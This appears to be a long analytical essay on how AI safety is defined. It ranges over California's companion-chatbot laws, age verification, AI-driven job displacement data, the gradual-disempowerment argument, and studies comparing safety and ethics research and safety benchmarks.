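California passed *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243) in October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, video-game characters that can only talk about the game, and simple voice assistants. ChatGPT is probably covered, even though it isn't sold as a companion, because it can sustain a relationship and people don't use it only for work.

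Definitions like this one determine which products have to change. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that, as states prepare such laws, technology companies are trying to have them written to exempt some of their key products.

Companies that offer companion chatbots in California must:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think it was;
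- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- warn users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors";
- for users they know to be minors, disclose that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

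From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

The Raine case suggests that referrals aren't enough. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its chatbot referred Raine to help more than 100 times before he died. SB 243 also requires a company's protocol to prevent harmful content, but the figure companies must report is the number of referrals. That number could rise because more users are in danger, because the software has become better at recognising them, or because it now wrongly flags harmless text such as song lyrics. A referral also depends on the user saying something that sounds suicidal, so a boy who asks only about the meaning of life might never receive one.

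The California legislature removed the part of SB 243 that dealt most directly with dependence. The July 2025 version would have required reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally, according to the legislative analysis *SB 243* (California Legislature, 2025). The final law has no such rule, so a chatbot may still flatter a 14-year-old to keep them talking, as it can with adults, as long as it shows a reminder to take a break every three hours. Governor Newsom vetoed another bill, AB 1064, which the privacy group EPIC says contained more substantial limits on chatbots.

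### Age checks and parental controls

SB 243's extra duties apply only to a user whom the company *knows* to be a minor, so a company that never asks users their age has fewer duties. Asking for a date of birth is easy, but any child can lie. An identity document is harder to fake, but it ties a real name to private conversations. Software can instead estimate a person's age from a face, or from what the person writes and when, but it will mistake some children for adults and some adults for children.

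Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its software recognises 90% of the minors and wrongly classes 5% of the adults as minors.

| | Treated as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

The software is right about most users, but one in three of the people it treats as minors is an adult. The company could make the software more lenient, but more children would get through. It could also let adults appeal by showing a passport, but that would bring back the privacy problem for 45,000 people. A separate service could partly solve this by checking the passport and telling the chatbot company only that the user is over 18. People would have to trust the checking service, but it would know nothing about their conversations.

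In their complaints against OpenAI, the states accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of failing to take appropriate steps to find out whether its users are children. A company can't easily do more to check users' ages without collecting information about them.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans failed on social media and will fail again with chatbots. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, and prefers transparency, safeguards aimed at documented harms, and better parental controls. These controls typically let parents link a child's account to their own, set hours of use, switch off some features and receive an alert if the software detects a crisis.

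Parental controls work well for content such as horror stories because they allow for differences in upbringing. They are a poor remedy for a defective product, since they protect only the children whose parents have the time and skill to use them. They can also harm a teenager who is asking for help because of something a parent has done. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, objects that a federal proposal called the CHATBOT Act would impose a single model of parenting on every family (*The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, 2026). The best reply is that some rules, such as a ban on encouraging self-harm, don't depend on anyone's model of parenting.

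### Newer laws, federal bills and a ballot measure

Children's use of chatbots became an issue in the midterms, and state legislators were already working on it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. In September Newsom signed several more California laws, which limit chatbot sessions and ban teenagers from "addictive" social media (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The laws also penalise technology companies for harm to children, according to the Associated Press. Limiting sessions addresses dependence more directly than a reminder does, although a short conversation can also be dangerous.

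After California's governor vetoed AB 1064, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure with similar limits, and in December 2025 OpenAI responded with a rival measure that copied SB 243. In January 2026 the two organizations backed a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), it would require companies to use age checks, prevent manipulation through emotional dependence or simulated romance, and give parents control over their children's use. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* also lists independent audits of the risks to minors, with reports to the state's attorney general.

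An audit that a company can fail would be a stronger safeguard than a published protocol. One critic quoted by LAist was more worried that the ballot measure would be hard to change. Any amendment would need two-thirds of the legislature, and he expected the technology to create new dangers within a year or two. Being hard to amend is a serious defect in any chatbot law, however good its first version. Newsom signed the September laws before Californians could have voted on the measure.

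Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026 Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, a federal framework covering children's safety, privacy and parents' powers (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). A July bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). In August a Senate committee approved four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when this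 Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Sexual-health advice to a 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells a chatbot that a condom broke last night and asks what she can do. The chatbot explains emergency contraception accurately, adds that it works better the sooner she takes it, suggests a test for infections and tells her where to find a clinic. Parents would disagree strongly about whether a chatbot should give a girl her age this answer.

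Answering her is safer than refusing under the engineers' definition, because pregnancy and infection are matters of health and a refusal that delays her by two days makes an unwanted pregnancy more likely. SB 243 doesn't forbid the answer either. It covers explicit images and chatbots directly stating that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, not advice on what to do afterwards. A cautious company might still block the whole subject, because parents may complain or sue if their daughter gets an answer, while a girl who is refused one probably won't.

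Parents have a good claim to decide what values they teach, and a parent could argue that the decision belongs to the family and that a company should not advise a child about sex without her parents' knowledge. But parents have a weaker claim to control medical information, and the law has often recognised this. Every American state lets at least some minors agree to treatment for sexually transmitted infections without a parent's permission. Automatically alerting parents would also discourage many girls from asking at all.

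Fearnley and Habli point out that safety depends on context, and a small change of context would make the same answer inadequate. If the girl mentioned that the man was 35 and had told her to keep quiet, she might be the victim of a crime, and advice on contraception that ignored this would be dangerous, even if accurate. If she were nine, the question itself would be a warning sign. If the chatbot moved from advice to sexual role-play, it would be doing something no health teacher may do, however accurate its facts. A filter that looks for sexual words would treat all four conversations alike.

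A chatbot can therefore be suitable for children and still discuss subjects that worry parents. To be safe for this girl, it must give accurate facts, refuse sexual role-play and recognise signs of abuse. Whether she should be having sex at 15 is a moral question on which people disagree, and calling one answer "safe" hides that disagreement.

### Toys and medicine bottles

Toy makers have long had to design for children who don't follow instructions. American rules ban toys for children under three if they contain parts small enough to fit into a test cylinder about the size of a young child's throat. Inspectors also drop, twist and pull toys, as toddlers do, to see whether small parts come off. A manufacturer can't avoid these rules by printing "ages 3 and up" on a rattle, since regulators also consider who will actually use it. By this standard, a minimum age in a chatbot's terms of service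 would do little to excuse a company that could see many younger children using the chatbot.

If millions of teenagers use a chatbot, its designers can foresee that some will be suicidal, even if they can't tell which ones. Similarly, a toy maker whose product chokes a child can't reply that the child was unusually inclined to put things in his mouth. In the Raine case, OpenAI's defence relies partly on Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. Those are relevant to whether ChatGPT caused his death, but they don't show that its design was good enough.

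A chatbot that was safe for every 12-year-old might be useless to a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who writes about murder. Child-resistant medicine bottles are a closer comparison than toys, because adults need what is inside the bottle but lose nothing when a rattle has no small parts. In American tests, at least 80% of young children must fail to open the bottle, even after seeing how it is done, and at least 90% of older adults must succeed. The rule limits both kinds of error without requiring either to be zero. Age checks for chatbots could similarly limit how many children get through and how many adults are shut out.

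People agree less about what a chatbot has to prevent than about what a toy has to. Everyone recognises choking as a harm, but the effects of a conversation can range from boring a child to contributing to a death. Counting every upsetting exchange as a safety failure would be vertical concept creep. Some toys already contain chatbots. A teddy bear with a chatbot inside has to pass the tests for loose eyes, but those tests don't cover its conversation. California legislators have proposed a separate bill on such toys, SB 867, which Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB243* lists as related.

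## Jobs and wages

Suppose a company employs 40 people to answer customers' calls, buys a chatbot that can handle most of them, and dismisses 15 of its staff. This is *displacement*, which means that people lose work or pay because AI does the tasks instead. The company would also displace workers if it kept all 40 on shorter hours, or if it stopped replacing people who left. In a hiring freeze, no current employee loses a job, but a school-leaver who would have been hired has to look elsewhere.

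The 25 people who remain may have different complaints. If software times their breaks and scores their tone of voice, the problem is surveillance. If the chatbot takes all the easy calls and leaves them the angry customers, their working conditions get worse. If the savings go to shareholders, inequality rises. Each of these can happen without displacement and needs its own remedy. A law against secret monitoring, for example, would not help the 15 people who left.

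### When the system works as intended

The chatbot in this call centre works as intended, the company acted lawfully, and callers wait less. With most safety problems, a more reliable system does less harm, but a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes can replace more people. Ordinary competition also puts people out of work, as when a good new restaurant drives the one next door out of business, but nobody calls that a safety problem.

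Even if a safety engineer treats job losses as a harm to prevent, it is hard to find a change to the system that would make them less likely. The obvious ways to protect call-centre jobs from a chatbot are to make the chatbot worse or keep it off the market. A designer could instead build a tool that helps staff answer calls, but the buyer might still use it to employ fewer people. Somebody would also have to decide how many lost jobs are tolerable, which is a political question.

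The broad definition of AI safety covers the call centre because the 15 people were harmed. But one of the lists of harms that Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw on describes economic harms as automation worsening existing inequalities. Under that description, losing work to automation matters mainly when the people who lose out were already poorer than those who gain. A well-paid translator who loses half her income to software has a weaker claim to count as harmed, although she may have to sell her house.

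The catastrophic definition leaves out 15 lost jobs, and 15,000 too, unless people in general lose their influence along with their work.

### What the labour data show

The United States has not had mass unemployment so far. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.03% for November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, although payroll employment fell by 6,000. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off only 1% of their workers in September and that new claims for unemployment benefit were averaging 195,000 a week, the lowest on record. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, but unemployment hasn't started to rise toward that range.

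Averages can hide losses in particular jobs. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment, but also narrower studies that found effects. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. In Britain, firms whose work is highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff.

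The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the monthly records of ADP, the largest American provider of payroll software. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used ADP's data on individual workers to compare occupations with high and low *exposure*, meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other occupations, after allowing for events that affected a whole firm, such as the loss of a big client.

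*No Widespread Displacement*, an update published in August 2026, applied a simpler comparison to both years and found that the gap for young workers had grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand tasks to AI. Young workers lost ground in jobs based on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers grew in jobs that people learn through practice.

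This pattern would be expected if AI were replacing beginners, but the economists don't claim to have shown that it is. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and when they allow for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. AI is a plausible cause of some of the decline, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

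Two papers from September 2026 reach apparently different conclusions about graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were five percentage points less likely to find work initially and earned 13% less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey and found no unusual rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026 compared with previous summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase.

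Both papers could be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers recent graduates in all subjects. If the most exposed subjects accounted for a fifth of graduates, a five-point fall in employment among those graduates would lower the overall rate by only one point, which a survey could easily miss. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café also counts as employed, though she earns much less than she expected.

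French data show that hiring can fall without an overall loss of jobs. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms.

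The newest American estimate is larger and less certain. In a November report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated that the United States has 1.5 million, or about 4.5%, fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pace from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. A slowdown in white-collar growth of two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, for reasons other than AI, would account for the whole shortfall. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

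Displacement can also reduce pay without reducing the number of jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used records of what people do with Claude to identify occupations where AI is actually used. They estimate that real wage growth in those occupations declined by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes in employment but little change in base pay.

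Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, found the greatest decline among low-paid service workers. This is odd because Bengio and colleagues say that AI's current users are mainly well-paid people in cognitive jobs. Low-paid Americans had unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, so some of the decline may be a return to normal.

### Why the measures disagree

An exposure score describes what AI could do in a job, whether or not the employer uses it that way. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and 40% in emerging ones, are highly exposed. Some of those workers will lose their jobs, some will get more done, and some work for employers that have never bought the software. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports on a survey of about 7,000 French firms. Of those with at least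 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, mostly in a limited or experimental way, and only 31% of the firms using it had noticed any gain in productivity. The firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

Vacancies depend on how many people leave as well as how many workers a firm needs. A firm with 1,000 employees that loses 100 each year will advertise 100 jobs a year to replace them. If the job market looks bad and only 70 leave, the firm will advertise 70 jobs. Vacancies will have fallen by 30%, but the firm will still employ 1,000 people.

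A gap in payroll data can also sound worse than it is, because it compares two groups. If the number of young people in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 95 while the number in other jobs rose from 100 to 117, the gap would be 19%, although only five jobs had disappeared. The gap would also be 19% if 19 exposed jobs had disappeared and the number in other jobs had not changed.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
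|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | Tasks that AI could do or assist with | Whether anyone uses AI for them, and whether it replaces the worker or helps her |
| Vacancies | Jobs that employers advertise | Whether a firm is shrinking or just losing fewer people |
| Payroll records | People in work, and their pay | Firms outside the sample, and what happens to people who aren't hired |
| Unemployment survey | People without work who are looking for it | Graduates who take worse jobs or go back to studying |
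| Benefit claims | People who have lost a job and apply for support | Young people who have never had a job |

Unemployment benefit claims give a quick warning of layoffs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to follow AI-related job loss in California. But if AI mainly affects people at the start of their careers, most of the harm won't appear in claims, because people generally need past earnings to qualify. A lack of layoffs is therefore weak evidence that young people are doing well.

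Remote work is a further complication. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation from home. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a similar link in France, where jobs that are easier to do remotely are also easier to automate. AI could explain this, because chatbots are well suited to work that consists entirely of typing and talking through a computer. But companies can also move such work abroad, and they may hesitate to hire beginners who would have no in-person guidance.

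For the economy as a whole, the studies that find no effect are still persuasive. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that on 14 October the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, again found no clear sign of an effect in employment data. This doesn't refute the evidence on young workers, because they make up a small part of the total.

### Safety or economic policy?

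Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that safety researchers have focused on harmful content, manipulation and existential risk and neglected livelihoods. They think the greatest immediate risk may be to "human agency and economic dignity in the workforce".

Earlier automation also created new work, but they believe companies are moving from AI that assists workers to AI that replaces them, and doing so faster than society can adapt. They also argue that insecurity harms people who keep their jobs. Economic theory assumes that people plan over a lifetime, saving while they earn well and spending the savings in retirement. But someone who can't guess what she will earn in five years may put off buying a home or having a child, even if her job turns out to be safe.

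Hazra and colleagues' argument about copyright shows a real difference between AI and the new restaurant. AI companies have trained models on the work of writers and artists, and the models now compete with those people, whereas the restaurant didn't copy its neighbour's recipes without paying. Hazra and colleagues cite research in which online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and those for image creation fell by 17% after image generators did. They propose collective licences and royalties, which would give some creative workers a claim to payment but would help receptionists less, because nobody copied their work.

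The paper is less convincing about why these problems belong to AI safety in particular. It also covers students' essays, political bias and the labelling of AI-generated text, which are only loosely related to employment. Most of its recommendations are for governments, such as better unemployment insurance and retraining. Hazra and colleagues describe the objection that markets will adapt and create new jobs, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, but they don't really answer it.

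One argument for leaving displacement to economic policy is that a clerk needs the same help whether she lost her job to a chatbot, a foreign competitor or a merger, so it would be unfair to help her only in the first case. Another is that finance ministries, unions and employment agencies already deal with job loss, while most AI researchers know little about it. Decisions about displacement also require weighing workers' losses against lower prices and better services for everybody else. Bengio and colleagues point out that the gains and the harm often come from the same use of AI, so an AI developer can't simply remove the harmful part.

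This is a strong argument about who should decide, but AI companies can still help by publishing data on how people use their models. They can see this use long before a statistical office can, and Edlich and Slok's study was possible only because Anthropic publishes such data. Bengio and colleagues name the shortage of information about real use as one of the main gaps in the evidence. A company can help fill that gap without deciding how much unemployment is acceptable.

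### From lost jobs to lost power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) connects jobs to the catastrophic definition. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future because institutions would no longer need people, even if no AI system rebelled and nobody intended it.

At present, they say, about 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and officials, and even a dictator has to worry that his soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

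If AI did nearly all the work people do, better and more cheaply, wages would fall and strikes would lose their power. Governments would rely on taxes from AI companies, and automated police would not refuse orders. The companies could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. In the milder outcome, people would live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. In the worse one, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford to live.

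This argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human labour. Labour's share of American income has been fairly stable for more than a century, despite tractors and computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex work, whereas AI may become better at the complex work too. Current data can't settle this, because a gap that affects only beginners could be the start of a general replacement or as far as replacement goes. According to Bengio and colleagues, economists disagree about future effects partly because they make different assumptions on this point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Customers may also still prefer a human nurse or teacher, even when a machine is cheaper.

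Kulveit and colleagues accept that people who lose their wages could avoid poverty by living on shares in companies or payments from the state. Their milder outcome requires only that people lose influence, so their most important premise is that people who aren't economically useful lose political power.

Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence is the *rentier state*, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such governments can often ignore their people and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners in most rich countries do little paid work, yet politicians are afraid to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs human police and taxpayers, and that pensioners vote in a system that working people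 keep going. The premise is plausible but untested, because no country has ever been able to do without its people's work, and so neither the oil states nor the pensioners are a close comparison.

The argument also requires that people fail to stop the process in time. A gradual change gives them years to notice, and American voters are already worried about jobs. But each step would look attractive by itself. A company that kept its human managers might lose to one that replaced them, and a government might fear falling behind its rivals. This premise is the hardest to judge because it depends on politics decades from now.

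Kulveit and colleagues have therefore given people who care mainly about catastrophes a good reason to study work, but not to study every job loss. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace up to 9% of American workers. If most of them found other jobs, the displacement would still cause a great deal of hardship, but it would not make people as a whole less necessary. A lasting fall in labour's share of income, or in the share of taxes that comes from wages, would be a better warning of disempowerment than a rise in unemployment.

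### Comparing the remedies

Retraining is the most popular proposal, but Bengio and colleagues say studies of its effectiveness have mixed results. It helps most when somebody knows which jobs will last. A course that teaches written rules and procedures may prepare people for the kind of work in which young people's job prospects are now getting worse, and the experience that still seems valuable is hard to get without a job.

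Notice of layoffs gives people time to look for work while they still have an income. American federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The strongest evidence of harm, however, is for reduced hiring. Notice would help workers in a sudden wave of layoffs, but it does nothing for graduates who can't get hired.

Income support helps people pay rent whatever the reason they lost their jobs, so officials don't have to work out whether AI was the cause. Unemployment insurance tends to leave out people who have never worked, so a government that wanted to help young people would have to change who qualifies. Goldman's economists found that automation displaces people faster during recessions, so a support system that is adequate in 2026 may be too small in a recession, when it is most needed.

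A tax on AI profits could pay for this support. It would be difficult to design, since almost every company will use AI and few will be able to say how much of their profit comes from it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it could also be politically dangerous. A government that got its revenue from a few AI companies and paid everyone else an allowance would be rather like an oil state, with people kept out of poverty but dependent on the government.

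Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, prefers full employment to cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. When employers compete for workers, workers can demand better pay and conditions, so his plan would protect some of their bargaining power as well as their income. But a new government could end jobs that exist only because the state pays for them, just as it could end cash payments.

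Slower deployment, one of the measures Bengio and colleagues list, would give people time to adapt. Hazra and colleagues see the logic but doubt that a slowdown would last, because development may move to another country. A hospital or tax office can introduce AI slowly if its government tells it to. But an exporter that waits may lose its customers to a foreign competitor that doesn't, and the exporter's workers could then lose their jobs anyway.

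No test of a model can replace these measures. Suppose tests show that a new model lets translators work twice as fast, and a country has 100 translators. If lower prices double the demand for translation, all 100 keep their jobs. If demand grows by only 20%, 60 translators can do all the work and the other 40 have to find other work. The test results are the same in both cases. Bengio and colleagues say that tests on realistic work tasks can indicate which occupations are likely to be affected, but may not reliably predict what happens to jobs or wages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps the route from displacement to a gradual loss of control, concludes that much of the work of managing this risk has to happen "downstream", in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

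## How the definition changes the evidence and the remedies

Researchers who want to prevent a future catastrophe study models because there are no victims to study yet. If they count every kind of harm as a safety problem, they can also interview users, investigate accidents and inspect payroll records. Almost all the AI safety papers at the main conferences rely on automated measurements, but tests of a model reveal little about what will happen to translators' jobs. The number of papers that count as safety papers also depends on the definition.

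### Counting safety papers

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. About three-quarters came from machine-learning conferences, a fifth from language-processing conferences, and only 2.5% from three conferences on ethics and society. A language model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or everything else. A second version of the model checked the 8,374 papers classed as safety or ethics and dropped those in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. It then recorded the methods and harms in the remaining 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

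The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. The two groups used very different evidence.

| What the abstract mentions | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
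| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Harm that AI causes to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Silva and Oduro took their definition of safety from the companies' frontier safety frameworks. It covers work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and on risks such as loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They defined ethics as research on the harms AI causes to people and groups. They call these definitions "a design choice" and warn that their result that research on race falls under ethics is "partly true by construction".

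The same problem affects the last row of the table. An ethics paper is about harm to people by definition, so a high figure is almost guaranteed. The model also had instructions not to count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so a safety paper about preventing an epidemic that could kill millions might count as mentioning no such harm. The rows on methods don't have this flaw, so they are better evidence that safety researchers mostly study models.

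Some of the results on race don't depend on the classes either. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in terms of safety. Several of the others found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. Such filters are safety measures, but the researchers who found the fault presented it as an ethics problem. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their counts fit that explanation but can't establish it, since researchers may also send papers on bias to ethics conferences because the reviewers there know the subject.

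Even when AI safety is defined around extreme risks, few safety papers address those risks directly. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The most common subject was interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Many interpretability researchers hope their work will eventually help prevent a catastrophe, so the count of 28 leaves out many people who are worried about extreme risks.

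Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for the 4,317 papers that appeared in both studies. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. Roytburg and Miller had counted work on robustness and on measuring a model's uncertainty as safety, while Silva and Oduro put most of it under reliability or ordinary machine learning. The engineering definition would also count much of this work as safety, so the number of safety papers in 2020 would be higher, and the growth since then would probably look less dramatic.

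### Do the two fields read each other?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers gathered from academic publications and the websites of laboratories and researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it discussed the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. A score of 1 or 2 on both scales counted as "disengagement", which described 95.4% of the papers. Of the remaining 163, 59 both discussed the other field seriously and tried to connect the two.

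A paper that cites the other field only in passing scores 2 and still counts as disengaged. Such papers make up 21% of all the ethics papers and 34% of the safety papers, so the 95.4% figure doesn't mean that 95.4% of researchers ignore the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a low score can't show that a researcher chose not to engage. Someone who writes about noise in camera images has no particular reason to discuss fairness.

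The scores are also fairly rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their scores matched the model's only moderately well. The match improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, but this made their check less independent.

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's whole approach, although only 1.5% did so. Some objected that people who worry about losing control of AI assume it works much better than it often does. This dispute is partly about evidence, because the objectors were looking at the failures of systems in use, while the safety researchers were looking at what later systems might be able to do.

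The co-authorship study measured whether safety and ethics researchers work together. Two researchers who have never written a paper together but share a co-author are two steps apart. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5%, so the gap between the fields is real but not enormous.

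They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields, and concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people. But the figure was still 53% with the field labels shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors, and would exist even if safety and ethics were a single field.

### Why safety researchers seldom study people

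*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics about the missing evidence, and interviewed 17 of them. Technical, governance and social researchers all valued research with people more than they practised it, so the shortage of such research isn't simply due to a belief that it is useless.

Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One interviewee had planned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI but couldn't run it after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. This difference gives young researchers who need publications a reason to prefer computational work.

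Definitions still seem to matter. Technical researchers saw less advantage in studying people than social researchers did, and respondents in general saw less advantage when the risk lay in the future. Preferring other methods is reasonable for a disaster that hasn't happened, but harder to defend for a chatbot that millions of people already use. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, so their sample probably under-represents people who care only about the technical side.

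### Safety scores that track capability

Most automated measurements of safety come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is. The title is their term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, -100% means it is reversed, and a figure near zero means the two are barely related. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

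| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get round its safeguards | -31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | -67% |
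| WMDP, biology section | It lacks knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon | -88% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks were closely correlated with model capability. A company could raise its ETHICS score just by training a bigger model, and that model would probably also know more about biological weapons.

The choice of formula can produce the same confusion. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two terms:

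$$\text{Brier score} = (p-c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is how often it is right, and a lower score is better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time scores about 0.05. The first term is zero for both because their confidence matches their accuracy, but the second model scores about five times better because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a 20% correlation.

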